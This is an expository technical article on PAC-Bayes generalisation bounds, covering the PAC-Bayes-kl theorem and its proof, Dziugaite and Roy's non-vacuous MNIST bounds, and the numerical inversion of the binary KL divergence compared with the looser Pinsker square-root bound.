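# Turning a PAC-Bayes KL bound into a usable test-error bound: the Pinsker relaxation and Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bounds for neural networks

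## The PAC-Bayes theorem and the quantities it needs

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that limit how often a classifier errs on new data, given how often it errs on its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the bounds hold with high probability over the random draw of the training data. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in the bound, a prior and a posterior, but the theorems do not require the assumptions of Bayesian statistics. David McAllester proved the first of these theorems in the late 1990s. In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger published a sharper version, which is the basis for much of the later numerical work.

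For large neural networks, learning theory long produced error bounds above 100 per cent, which hold for any classifier and so carry no information. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what were, to their knowledge, the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Their bounds on the error were 16 to 22 per cent on a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The theorem behind their result bounds a divergence between the training error and the true error, and the user has to derive a bound on the true error from that.

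### Errors, confidence and "non-vacuous"

The setting is binary classification. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of numbers, such as the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image, and y is a label, −1 or +1. The m training examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and so does every future example (the usual abbreviation is i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed"). A classifier h maps each x to a label. Its training error ê(h) is the fraction of the m training examples that it labels wrongly, and its true error e(h) is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example. Both are averages of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. (The formula for this loss in Dziugaite and Roy's paper has an equals sign where the sense needs ≠.)

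If somebody fixes h before looking at the data, the two errors stand to each other as the observed frequency of heads stands to the bias of a coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the values in Dziugaite and Roy's main bound, the added term is about 0.006.

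δ is the failure probability that the user accepts, and 1−δ is the confidence. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that this probability is over the random draw of the sample, not over the true error. The true error of a fixed classifier is an unknown constant, while its training error changes from one draw of the data to the next. The bound computed from any one training set is either true or false, and δ = 0.025 means that if we repeated the procedure with new training sets, on average at most one in forty would give a false bound.

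Error rates never exceed 1, so an upper bound is vacuous if it is 1 or more and non-vacuous if it is below 1. A non-vacuous bound can still be uninformative, because with two classes of about equal size, a coin toss errs half the time, and only a bound below 0.5 shows that the classifier has learned anything. Dziugaite and Roy describe one bound they computed by another method as non-vacuous but trivial, because it did not beat guessing.

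### Why counting parameters fails

Training breaks the condition that h is fixed in advance. The optimiser searches a huge set of classifiers for one with a low training error, and some of the success of such a search may be luck. The classical remedy is to make the bound hold for every classifier in the set at once. For a finite set H the union bound does this (the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities). It divides δ equally among the |H| classifiers, with the result that, for all h in H together,

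e(h) ≤ ê(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

One network in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments has a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights and biases. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, H has 2 to the power 32 × 471,000 members, and ln|H| is about 10.4 million. Dividing by 2m = 110,000 and taking the square root gives an added term of about 9.7, so the limit on the error rate is about 970 per cent. For the term to drop below 1, the network would have to be stored in about a third of a bit per weight.

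The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension gives a finer count, which also covers infinite sets of classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers shatter. A set of classifiers shatters N points if it contains, for each of the 2^N ways of labelling those points, a classifier that produces that labelling. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) bounded the VC dimension for networks of rectified linear units, which output max(0, x) for an input x. Among networks with W weights in L layers, the largest VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL ln(W/L) and WL ln W. It therefore grows somewhat faster than the number of weights, and Dziugaite and Roy note that for neural networks it is typically at least that number.

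When the VC dimension far exceeds m, no proof can make a bound of this type useful. Suppose that a family of networks shatters N points, and that examples come uniformly from those points with some fixed labelling. A training set of m examples contains at most m of the points. Because the family shatters the points, it includes a network that labels every training example correctly and every other point wrongly. That network has a training error of 0 and a true error of at least 1 − m/N. A bound that holds for every network in the family and every data distribution must cover this network, so with N = 471,000 and m = 55,000 it can never fall below 0.88. Seldin similarly proves that, with random labels and N = 2m, the largest gap between true and training error is at least 0.25 on average.

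Such bounds are vacuous even for quite small networks. Dziugaite and Roy give 72 units as a size at which this happens. A first layer of 72 units on 784 pixels has 56,448 weights, more than the number of training examples in their MNIST split. For their own networks, the best available upper bounds on the VC dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

Yet networks of this size do predict well on new data. The perverse network in the argument above exists, but ordinary training on real labels evidently does not produce it. A useful bound should therefore depend on what training produced, not on everything it could have produced. Seldin compares the VC approach to a buffet, where customers pay at the entrance for whatever they might eat, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay afterwards for the dishes they took.

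### Stochastic networks, priors and posteriors

PAC-Bayes replaces the single classifier with a distribution over classifiers in order to measure how much a learner has "taken". A stochastic network Q is a probability distribution over the weights. For every prediction, the user draws fresh weights from Q and runs the resulting network once. The training error ê(Q) is the average of ê(h) when h is drawn from Q, and the true error e(Q) is the same average of e(h). A bound on e(Q) therefore limits the average error over randomly perturbed networks, but does not guarantee the same limit for any single network, including the one at the centre of Q.

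The bound compares Q with another distribution P over the same weights. P, called the prior, can be any distribution chosen without using the m training examples, and a poor choice loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Q, called the posterior, may depend on those examples in any way. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues stress in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that these terms have little in common with their Bayesian counterparts, since P is a tool for the analysis that the learning algorithm need not use, and Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule.

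The distance between the two is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q||P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) ],

where E_Q stands for the average over h drawn from Q, and Q(h) and P(h) are probabilities or, for continuous weights, densities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if Q and P coincide and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q puts probability where P puts none. Suppose that P spreads evenly over 1,000 classifiers. Keeping Q = P costs nothing. Spreading Q evenly over the ten classifiers with the lowest training error costs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and settling on a single one costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the ten are equally good on the training data, there is no reason to pay the extra 2.3 nats, and a learner who refrains from choosing among them gets a better bound.

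The count over 32-bit weights fails for the same reason. If the prior P is uniform over all settings of 471,000 such weights, a posterior concentrated on a single network has a KL divergence from P of the full 10.4 million nats. With continuous weights and a Gaussian prior, the divergence is infinite because a single network has probability zero under P. The bound for real-valued weights therefore concerns stochastic networks, not deterministic ones. The spread-out posteriors that Dziugaite and Roy found for MNIST with its true labels have KL divergences of only 5,144 to 8,558 nats.

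The theorem also uses the KL divergence in its simplest case, between two coins. For coins of bias q and p, the binary KL divergence is

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ),

with the convention that 0 ln 0 = 0. It is zero at p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. Its meaning comes from coin tossing. As Seldin shows, if a coin of bias p is tossed m times, the probability of observing a frequency of exactly k/m is at most exp(−m·kl(k/m||p)), and at least that value divided by m+1. So kl measures how surprising a frequency is. A fixed classifier with a true error of 5 per cent shows a training error of exactly 3 per cent on 55,000 examples with probability at most e^(−268), because kl(0.03||0.05) is about 0.0049. A gap of equal size near one half is far less surprising: kl(0.50||0.52) is only about 0.0008. A bound in terms of kl therefore allows a smaller gap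 when errors are rare than when they are frequent, and an inequality such as Hoeffding's, with the same added term at every error level, loses that distinction.

### The theorem and its two logarithmic terms

Choose a prior P and a δ between 0 and 1, and then draw the m training examples. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is the statement that, with probability at least 1−δ over that draw, for all distributions Q at once,

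kl( ê(Q) || e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(m/δ) ) / (m−1).

This is the form that Dziugaite and Roy take from Langford and Seeger. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which the literature usually cites by the year 2004, proved a tighter one:

kl( ê(Q) || e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

In either form, the right-hand side is the complexity term c. It consists of a term that grows with the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), which the learner controls, and a logarithmic term that depends only on m and δ.

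Authors state the older bound with slightly different constants. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) gives Langford and Seeger's version with m in the logarithm, Rivasplata and colleagues use m+1 with a denominator of m, and Maurer compares his result with a version that has 2m in the logarithm and a denominator of m−1. These differences are negligible for a data set of MNIST's size. At m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, ln(m/δ) is 14.6 nats and ln(2√m/δ) is 9.8 nats. The smallest KL divergence in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments is 5,144 nats, so even the larger logarithm adds less than 0.3 per cent. Divided by m, that logarithm contributes 0.00027 to c, while the divergence contributes 0.094.

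The gain is easier to see in the confidence. Maurer calls his improvement "not spectacular, but significant". With 10,000 examples, he notes, a bound that the older form guarantees with a failure probability of 1 in 100 holds under his form with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. The weak dependence on δ also helps the user, since a failure probability a thousand times smaller adds just 6.9 nats to the numerator. But with a few dozen examples and a small KL divergence, the logarithm can be a large part of c.

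### Proof

The proof uses f(h) = m·kl(ê(h)||e(h)), which measures how misleading the training data are about a single classifier h. It must bound the average of f over Q, where the learner chose Q after seeing the data. It does this by replacing that average with one over the prior.

For any function f and any distributions Q and P,

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[ exp f(h) ].

This is the change of measure inequality. To derive it, we split f(h) into ln(Q(h)/P(h)) plus ln( exp f(h) · P(h)/Q(h) ) and average both parts over Q. The first part averages to KL(Q||P). By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second part is at most the logarithm of the average of exp f(h) · P(h)/Q(h) over Q, and the factor P(h)/Q(h) turns that into an average of exp f(h) over P. The derivation doesn't use any randomness in the data, so the inequality holds for every training set and every Q.

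What remains is to bound exp f(h), and here h no longer depends on the data. Take one fixed classifier with true error p. The number k of its training errors follows a binomial distribution: k errors have probability C(m,k) p^k (1−p)^(m−k), where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of m. Writing out the definition of kl gives

exp( m·kl(k/m||p) ) = (k/m)^k (1−k/m)^(m−k) / ( p^k (1−p)^(m−k) ).

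On multiplying this by the probability of k errors, the unknown p cancels. The expected value of exp f(h) over training sets is therefore the sum, for k from 0 to m, of

C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1−k/m)^(m−k),

which is the same for every classifier with a true error strictly between 0 and 1. (If p is 0 or 1, the expectation is simply 1.) Each summand is itself a binomial probability, that of k heads from a coin of bias k/m, so it is at most 1. There are m+1 summands, and the expectation is at most m+1.

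Maurer improved the bound from m+1 to 2√m by estimating the summands more carefully. Stirling's formula for factorials shows that, for k between 1 and m−1, a summand is at most about √( m / (2πk(m−k)) ). The sum of 1/√(k(m−k)) over those k never exceeds π. Adding the two end terms, which are 1 each, gives a total of at most e^(1/(12m))·√(πm/2) + 2, which is below 2√m for m ≥ 8. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that a numerical check confirms the 2√m limit for m from 1 to 7. At m = 55,000, the careful estimate is 296, compared with 469 for 2√m and 55,001 for m+1.

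Now let Z stand for E_P[exp f(h)], the prior average from the change of measure inequality. Z is random because the training set is random. Its expected value is an average over training sets of an average over classifiers. Since P does not depend on the training set, the order of the two averages is free, and taking the one over training sets first gives at most 2√m for every h, hence at most 2√m overall. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, Z is at most 2√m/δ, and then for every Q

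E_Q[ m·kl(ê(h)||e(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ).

The left-hand side is an average of divergences, while the theorem bounds the divergence between the averages ê(Q) and e(Q). Since kl is jointly convex, Jensen's inequality again shows that kl(ê(Q)||e(Q)) is at most the average of kl(ê(h)||e(h)) over Q. Dividing by m gives Maurer's form. With m+1 in place of 2√m, the same argument gives (KL(Q||P) + ln((m+1)/δ))/m. For m of 2 or more, this is smaller than Dziugaite and Roy's right-hand side, so m+1 is enough to prove their version.

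Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest of these steps. He also shows that the exponential moment of a classifier with a true error strictly between 0 and 1 is at least √m, so removing the √m from the bound, if possible at all, would take a completely different proof. There is some reason to hope for one, because for a single classifier fixed in advance, kl(ê(h)||e(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m holds with probability at least 1−δ, with no term in m inside the logarithm. The PAC-Bayes bound with Q = P has the same form plus an extra ln(2√m)/m. In 2021, Foong and colleagues still listed whether this extra term can be removed as an open question, which they traced to Langford's 2002 thesis. At m = 55,000 the term is about 0.0001.

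### What may depend on the training data

The only probabilistic step in the proof bounds Z, which depends on the training set and P but not on Q. If Z is at most 2√m/δ for a training set, the inequality holds for that training set and every Q, because the change of measure inequality is deterministic. A single use of Markov's inequality therefore replaces a union bound over infinitely many posteriors. The learner may inspect the data, try a million candidates for Q and keep the one with the lowest bound. Foong and colleagues state that the bound is valid even when Q is chosen by minimising it. The learner can thus use all the data both to train Q and to bound its error, without holding back a test set. Dziugaite and Roy credit McAllester with the corresponding learning algorithm, which fixes δ and P, collects the data, finds the Q with the smallest bound and predicts with it.

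Unlike Q, P must be chosen without using the training data. Suppose someone trains a network to zero error on images whose labels are coin flips, then puts both P and Q entirely on that network. Then KL(Q||P) = 0 and ê(Q) = 0, so at m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025 Maurer's form would limit the true error to 0.00018, although it is actually 0.5. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, whose experiments prompted Dziugaite and Roy's work, have trained large networks to almost no error on randomised labels.

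In this example, the proof fails at the step that exchanges the two averages. The limit of 2√m applies when the number of training errors is binomial, which is true of a classifier fixed in advance but not of one selected because it fits these examples. Rivasplata and colleagues identify the exchange of averages as the step where the standard argument needs a prior that does not depend on the data. Their more general theorem allows the prior to depend on the training set, but its users must then bound the exponential moment another way. Under the standard theorem, P may still depend on anything independent of the m examples, such as the network's architecture, other data sets, or the random initial weights.

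### From a divergence to an error rate

Everything in the bound except e(Q) is now a number that one can compute or at least estimate. With round figures close to those of the MNIST experiments, ê(Q) = 0.03, KL(Q||P) = 5,000, m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the complexity term c is 0.0912 in the Langford-Seeger form and 0.0911 in Maurer's. The theorem then gives, with confidence 0.975,

0.03 ln( 0.03/e(Q) ) + 0.97 ln( 0.97/(1−e(Q)) ) ≤ 0.0912.

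The unknown e(Q) appears inside two logarithms, and no simple formula isolates it. The task is to compute an upper bound on e(Q) from ê(Q), KL(Q||P), m and δ. This bound is the largest error rate that still satisfies the inequality, called the kl inverse and written kl⁻¹(ê(Q)|c).

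## Inverting the binary KL divergence numerically

For a training error q and a complexity term c, the kl inverse is

kl⁻¹(q|c) = max { p in [0, 1] : kl(q||p) ≤ c }.

A few lines of code can compute this maximum, but a careless implementation may return a value slightly below it, which is not a valid bound. The example below uses q = 0.028 and c = 0.0940, the values for Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST network with one hidden layer of 600 units.

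### Shape of the divergence

Fix q strictly between 0 and 1 and let p vary. The derivative of kl(q||p) with respect to p is

(1−q)/(1−p) − q/p = (p−q) / (p(1−p)),

which is negative for p below q and positive for p above it. The second derivative, (1−q)/(1−p)² + q/p², is positive everywhere, so the function is convex. Its graph is a bowl that touches zero at p = q and rises to infinity as p approaches 0 or 1.

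For any c > 0, the graph therefore crosses the height c exactly once to the right of q. Every p between q and the crossing satisfies kl(q||p) ≤ c, and every p beyond it violates the inequality. The value of p at the crossing is the kl inverse, kl⁻¹(q|c), so e(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(ê(Q)|c) is the tightest upper bound on e(Q) that the theorem's inequality implies.

There is a second crossing to the left of q. In the example, the two crossings are at about 0.0004 and 0.161, so the theorem also rules out a true error below 0.04 per cent. That lower limit is of little use here, but a root-finding routine that searches to the left of q may return the lower crossing instead of the upper one.

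The inverse increases in both of its arguments. A larger c admits more values of p, so the maximum cannot decrease. For q, let r be the inverse at q, and let q′ be a larger training error. If q′ is at least r, then the inverse at q′ is also at least r, because the inverse at q′ is never below q′. If q′ lies between q and r, it is closer to r than q is, so kl(q′||r) is smaller than kl(q||r). Therefore r still satisfies the inequality for q′, and the inverse at q′ is at least r.

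This matters in practice because users often know only upper limits on the two inputs. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) relies on it for the training error of a stochastic network, which nobody can compute exactly. The paper replaces that error with an upper limit obtained by sampling, and the result is still a bound. An upper limit can replace KL(Q||P) in the same way.

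### Special values, and the lack of a formula

With no training errors the equation is easy to solve. At q = 0 the divergence reduces to −ln(1−p), and setting this equal to c gives

kl⁻¹(0|c) = 1 − e^(−c).

For c = 0.0940 this is 0.0897. A stochastic network with the same complexity term but no training errors would have a bound of 9.0 per cent instead of 16.1, so a training error of 2.8 per cent raises the bound by about 7 points. *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* (2018) also gives the inverse as q when c = 0 and as 1 when q = 1. At q = 1/2 the equation is quadratic, with the solution (1 + √(1−e^(−2c)))/2.

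For general q, Dziugaite and Roy knew of no simple formula, and García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, still describe an analytical expression as unknown. Rewriting the equation shows the difficulty. Since 0.028 is 7/250, multiplying kl(q||p) = c by 250 and taking exponentials turns it into

p^7 (1−p)^243 = constant,

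a polynomial equation of degree 250. Polynomials of such a degree have in general no solution in terms of roots and powers. Numerically, on the other hand, the problem is about as easy as they come, because it has one unknown and a function that only rises.

### Bisection

Bisection, the method used in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), keeps an interval that contains the crossing and halves it repeatedly. For q below 1:

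1. Set the lower end to q and the upper end to 1.
2. Compute kl(q||p) at the midpoint p.
3. If the result is greater than c, make p the new upper end. Otherwise make it the new lower end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the interval is short enough, then return the upper end.

In the example, the first two midpoints, 0.514 and 0.271, are too high, and the third, 0.1495, is too low. After ten halvings the interval runs from 0.1609 to 0.1618, and after twenty it is less than a millionth wide. The method needs no derivative or starting guess, and it always converges.

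### Newton's method

Newton's method takes fewer steps. Write h(p) = kl(q||p) − c, so that the inverse is the root of h above q. At the current guess p, the method replaces the graph of h by its tangent and moves to the point where the tangent crosses zero:

p_new = p − h(p)/h′(p), with h′(p) = (1−q)/(1−p) − q/p.

Dziugaite and Roy's appendix has h(c) in the numerator, a misprint for h(p). Anyone who copies it literally moves away from the root in the example, from 0.245 to 0.296 in the first step. Their recipe, with the misprint corrected, is:

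1. Start at p₀ = q + √(c/2).
2. If p₀ is 1 or more, return 1.
3. Otherwise apply the Newton step a fixed number of times and return the result. They used five steps.

For q = 0.028 and c = 0.0940 the start is 0.028 + √0.047 = 0.2448. The divergence there is

0.028 ln(0.028/0.2448) + 0.972 ln(0.972/0.7552) = −0.0607 + 0.2453 = 0.1846,

which exceeds c by 0.0906. The derivative is 1.2871 − 0.1144 = 1.1727. Dividing 0.0906 by 1.1727 gives a step of 0.0773, and the new guess is 0.1675. Further steps go the same way:

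| Steps taken | p | Divergence at p | Derivative at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244795 | 0.18459 | 1.1727 |
| 1 | 0.167545 | 0.10054 | 1.0005 |
| 2 | 0.161004 | 0.09405 | 0.9846 |
| 3 | 0.160952 | 0.09400 | 0.9845 |

Two steps are enough for three correct decimals, and a third reduces the error to a few billionths. The bound is 0.161, which matches the figure Dziugaite and Roy report for this network.

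### Why stopping early is safe

Every guess in the table is above the root, and this is true for any q and c for which the recipe takes Newton steps. Let r be the root, and suppose that the current guess p is above r and below 1. Then h(p) and h′(p) are both positive, so the step goes down. It cannot go below r, because a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. At r this says

0 = h(r) ≥ h(p) + h′(p)(r − p),

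and solving for r gives r ≤ p − h(p)/h′(p) = p_new. So r ≤ p_new < p, and the argument applies again to p_new.

The iteration can start at q + √(c/2), which is never below r because Pinsker's inequality gives kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p−q)². The guesses then decrease towards r without passing it. Because they are decreasing and bounded below, they have a limit, so the steps shrink to zero. Each step is h(p)/h′(p) and h′ is bounded, so h must be zero at the limit, which is therefore r. Every guess, including the starting point, is at least kl⁻¹(q|c), so a user can stop at any step and have a valid bound on the true error, apart from rounding in the last digits.

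Five steps are nearly always enough. In a hard case, with q = 0 and c = 1.99, the starting guess of 0.9975 lies on the steep part of the curve next to 1. After five steps the guess is 0.8636, and the exact value is 0.8633.

The recipe loses more tightness when p₀ reaches 1. With q = 0 and c = 2 it returns 1, which is valid but needlessly vacuous, while bisection returns the actual inverse, 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865. The difference doesn't matter with two classes of equal size, since a bound of 0.865 is worse than guessing. With ten such classes, guessing errs 90 per cent of the time, so 0.865 is better than guessing and the recipe fails to return a useful bound.

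Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, object to Newton's method because local root-finding has no "a priori guarantees on convergence to a global solution". This is true of Newton's method in general, and a bad starting point can make it fail here. At p = 0.03, just above q, the curve is almost flat, so the first step lands at about 1.40, where the logarithm is undefined. But the convexity argument guarantees convergence from any starting point between the root and 1. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, recommend Newton iterations because of the same two properties, convexity and monotonicity above the observed frequency. They use the inverse to compute an upper confidence limit on the payoff of a slot machine.

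Majumdar and colleagues instead compute the inverse by maximising p subject to kl(q||p) ≤ c. This problem is convex because the allowed values of p form an interval, and standard software solves it to within a numerical tolerance. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) does much the same with a geometric program, another type of convex problem. This is convenient for someone who already uses such a solver, but it seems more complicated than necessary for a single unknown.

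A minimisation can also produce the inverse. For every a > 0,

kl⁻¹(q|c) ≤ (1 − e^(−aq−c)) / (1 − e^(−a)),

and the smallest value of the right-hand side over all a is the inverse itself. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) proves this equality for its own bound, with an argument it takes from Letarte and colleagues. Here too an imperfect search errs on the safe side. It also gives a quick check on a pocket calculator: in the example, a = 2 yields (1 − e^(−0.15))/(1 − e^(−2)) = 0.1611, and the best a, about 1.9, yields 0.1610.

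### Practical traps

Bisection should return the upper end of its final interval, because the lower end and the midpoint can both fall below the root and so understate the bound. After seven halvings in the example, the interval runs from 0.1571 to 0.1647, and its midpoint, 0.16089, is slightly below the root, 0.16095. More halvings would make this gap negligible, but the upper end is never below the root and takes no extra computation to return. For the same reason, the last digit of a published bound should be rounded up. Whatever the method, a returned value p above q is a valid bound if kl(q||p) ≥ c, which can be checked with one more evaluation of the divergence.

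When the training error q is exactly 0 or 1, the formula needs a second convention besides the one for 0 ln 0. Garivier and Cappé state it: x ln(x/0) is infinite for positive x. Code often has to handle these cases explicitly, because in many languages 0 × ln 0 evaluates to "not a number", and every less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false. A bisection routine that raises the lower end if the divergence is below c, and otherwise reduces the upper end, will then reduce the upper end every time. At q = 0 it converges to 0, wrongly giving a test-error bound of 0. It is best to handle the two cases separately, returning 1 − e^(−c) for q = 0 and 1 for q = 1. Replacing q = 0 with a very small positive value is also safe, because the inverse increases in q.

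In kl(q||p), the training error comes first and the unknown true error second. The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the arguments and solving kl(p||0.028) = 0.0940 for p gives 0.124 instead of 0.161, which looks plausible but is not supported by the theorem. Notation also varies between papers: García-Pérez and colleagues write p for the training error and q for the true error, the reverse of Dziugaite and Roy.

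**Logarithms to the wrong base.** The complexity term c is in nats, so the binary divergence must use natural logarithms. If the divergence uses base-2 logarithms instead, the example gives 0.130, which is again too low. Putting c in bits and the divergence in nats gives 0.201, which is valid but looser than necessary.

A test with a known answer will catch swapped arguments or a wrong logarithm base, which checking that kl(q||p) ≥ c will miss if the check calls the same faulty function. For q = 10⁻⁹ and c = 0.0940, a correct routine returns 0.0897, almost exactly the closed form for q = 0, 1 − e^(−c). Using a tiny positive q avoids the code's special case for q = 0, which could hide the mistake.

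## Replacing the inverse by a square root, and what that costs

The starting point of Newton's method, q + √(c/2), is already an upper bound on the true error, and computing it needs no iteration:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √(c/2).

This is the Pinsker relaxation of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Anyone can evaluate it on a calculator or differentiate it by hand. But for the 600-unit network of the running example (q = 0.028, c = 0.0940), it bounds the test error by 24.5 per cent, while the exact inverse gives 16.1 per cent.

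### Proof for two coins

The relaxation follows from Pinsker's inequality, which for two coins is

kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p−q)².

To prove the inequality, fix q and let p move away from q. Both sides are zero at p = q. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to p is (p−q)/(p(1−p)), and that of the right-hand side is 4(p−q). Since p(1−p) is at most 1/4, the left-hand side rises at least as fast as the right-hand side when p moves away from q in either direction, so it is never smaller. The inequality also holds at p = 0 and p = 1, where the divergence is infinite unless p = q.

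Dekel and Dvijotham (2011), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis*, fix p instead and vary q. The second derivative of kl(q||p) − 2(p−q)² with respect to q is 1/(q(1−q)) − 4, which is never negative because q(1−q) is at most 1/4. The difference is therefore convex in q, and since its value and slope are both zero at q = p, it is never negative.

If kl(ê(Q)||e(Q)) ≤ c, then 2(e(Q)−ê(Q))² ≤ c, and taking the square root gives the relaxed bound. With the complexity term from Maurer's theorem it reads

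e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The factor 2 in the denominator is easy to omit. Dekel and Dvijotham include it in their lemma but drop it when they apply the lemma to the PAC-Bayes theorem. Their result is still valid but looser. In the running example it would give 0.028 + √0.0940, or 33.5 per cent.

Textbooks usually state Pinsker's inequality for any two distributions: the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(KL/2). Garivier (2018), in *Machine Learning 3*, derives this from the version for coins. Recording only whether the event happened turns the two distributions into two coins, and it never increases the KL divergence because it only discards information. PAC-Bayes needs only the version for coins, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. The name comes from Mark Pinsker's 1960 book, although Rioul (2023), in *A Historical Perspective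 on Schützenberger-Pinsker Inequalities*, points to earlier work in Marcel-Paul Schützenberger's 1953 thesis. Pinsker's own constant was worse, and others later found the optimal one.

### McAllester's earlier bound

Historically the square root came first. McAllester's theorem of 1999 already had this form. The statement in McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, is

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m−1) ).

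The proof starts from a bound for a single fixed classifier, whose training and true errors differ by x or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mx²), and doesn't use the binary KL divergence. If Δ is the difference between the two errors, this bound implies that the expected value of exp((2m−1)Δ²) is at most 4m. The rest of the proof follows that of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. It produces ln(4m/δ) in the numerator, and McAllester rounds ln 4, about 1.39, up to 2. The idea of working with the average of Δ² came from Robert Schapire. The 1999 proof had derived the square root less directly.

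As García-Pérez and colleagues note, applying Pinsker's inequality to Maurer's theorem gives McAllester's bound with better constants. For large data sets the improvement is tiny. With a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the added term is 0.2166 in McAllester's version and 0.2165 in the newer one. So nearly all of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound's improvement over McAllester's comes from the exact inverse, and relaxing it with Pinsker's inequality loses that improvement.

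Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, similarly applies Pinsker's inequality to the kl bound for a single classifier tested on fresh examples and obtains Hoeffding's bound.

### Size of the loss

The proof replaced p(1−p) with its maximum, 1/4. Since p(1−p) is the variance of a single toss of a coin with bias p, the relaxation uses a fair coin's variance for every p. In the running example, p moves from 0.028 to 0.161 and the variance rises from 0.027 to 0.135, so 1/4 is too high throughout.

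For a fixed q strictly between 0 and 1 and a small c, the inverse stays close to q, the variance hardly changes, and kl(q||p) is approximately (p−q)²/(2q(1−q)). Solving for p gives

kl⁻¹(q|c) ≈ q + √(2q(1−q)c).

The relaxed gap √(c/2) is larger than this by a factor of 1/(2√(q(1−q))), which is 1 at q = 1/2, 1.7 at q = 0.1 and 5 at q = 0.01. The relaxation therefore barely loosens the bound for a classifier that is close to guessing, but loosens it a lot for a good one.

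The approximation is useful for understanding the loss, but it is not a bound, so reporting it as one would be wrong. It is accurate only when the gap is small compared with q. In the running example, the gap is almost five times as large as q, and the approximation gives 0.100 instead of 0.161.

The approximation fails at q = 0 because the variance there is zero. The exact inverse is then 1 − e^(−c), or about c when c is small, while the relaxed bound is √(c/2). At c = 0.01 they are 0.00995 and 0.0707, a factor of seven apart. The factor grows as c shrinks, because halving c nearly halves the exact bound but reduces the relaxed one by only 29 per cent. If the numerator of c stays the same as m grows, the exact bound falls in proportion to 1/m and the relaxed one in proportion to 1/√m. Langford, writing about test sets, describes gains of this sort as "functional (rather than merely constant)"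 and links them to the shrinking variance of the binomial distribution as the true error approaches zero.

Garivier makes a related comparison using a coin that lands heads with small probability μ. The probability that at least a fraction 2μ of n tosses are heads is at most exp(−n·kl(2μ||μ)), and kl(2μ||μ) is at least 0.386μ. Hoeffding's inequality replaces kl(2μ||μ) with 2μ², which Garivier calls "very poor (as expected)" for small μ. With μ = 0.01 and 10,000 tosses, the first bound is about e^(−39) and Hoeffding's is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.

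The table gives the exact inverse followed by the relaxed bound, rounded to three decimals.

| Training error q | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 / 0.022 | 0.010 / 0.071 | 0.095 / 0.224 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 / 0.032 | 0.031 / 0.081 | 0.128 / 0.234 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 / 0.072 | 0.087 / 0.121 | 0.206 / 0.274 |
| 0.2 | 0.218 / 0.222 | 0.260 / 0.271 | 0.410 / 0.424 |
| 0.5 | 0.522 / 0.522 | 0.570 / 0.571 | 0.713 / 0.724 |

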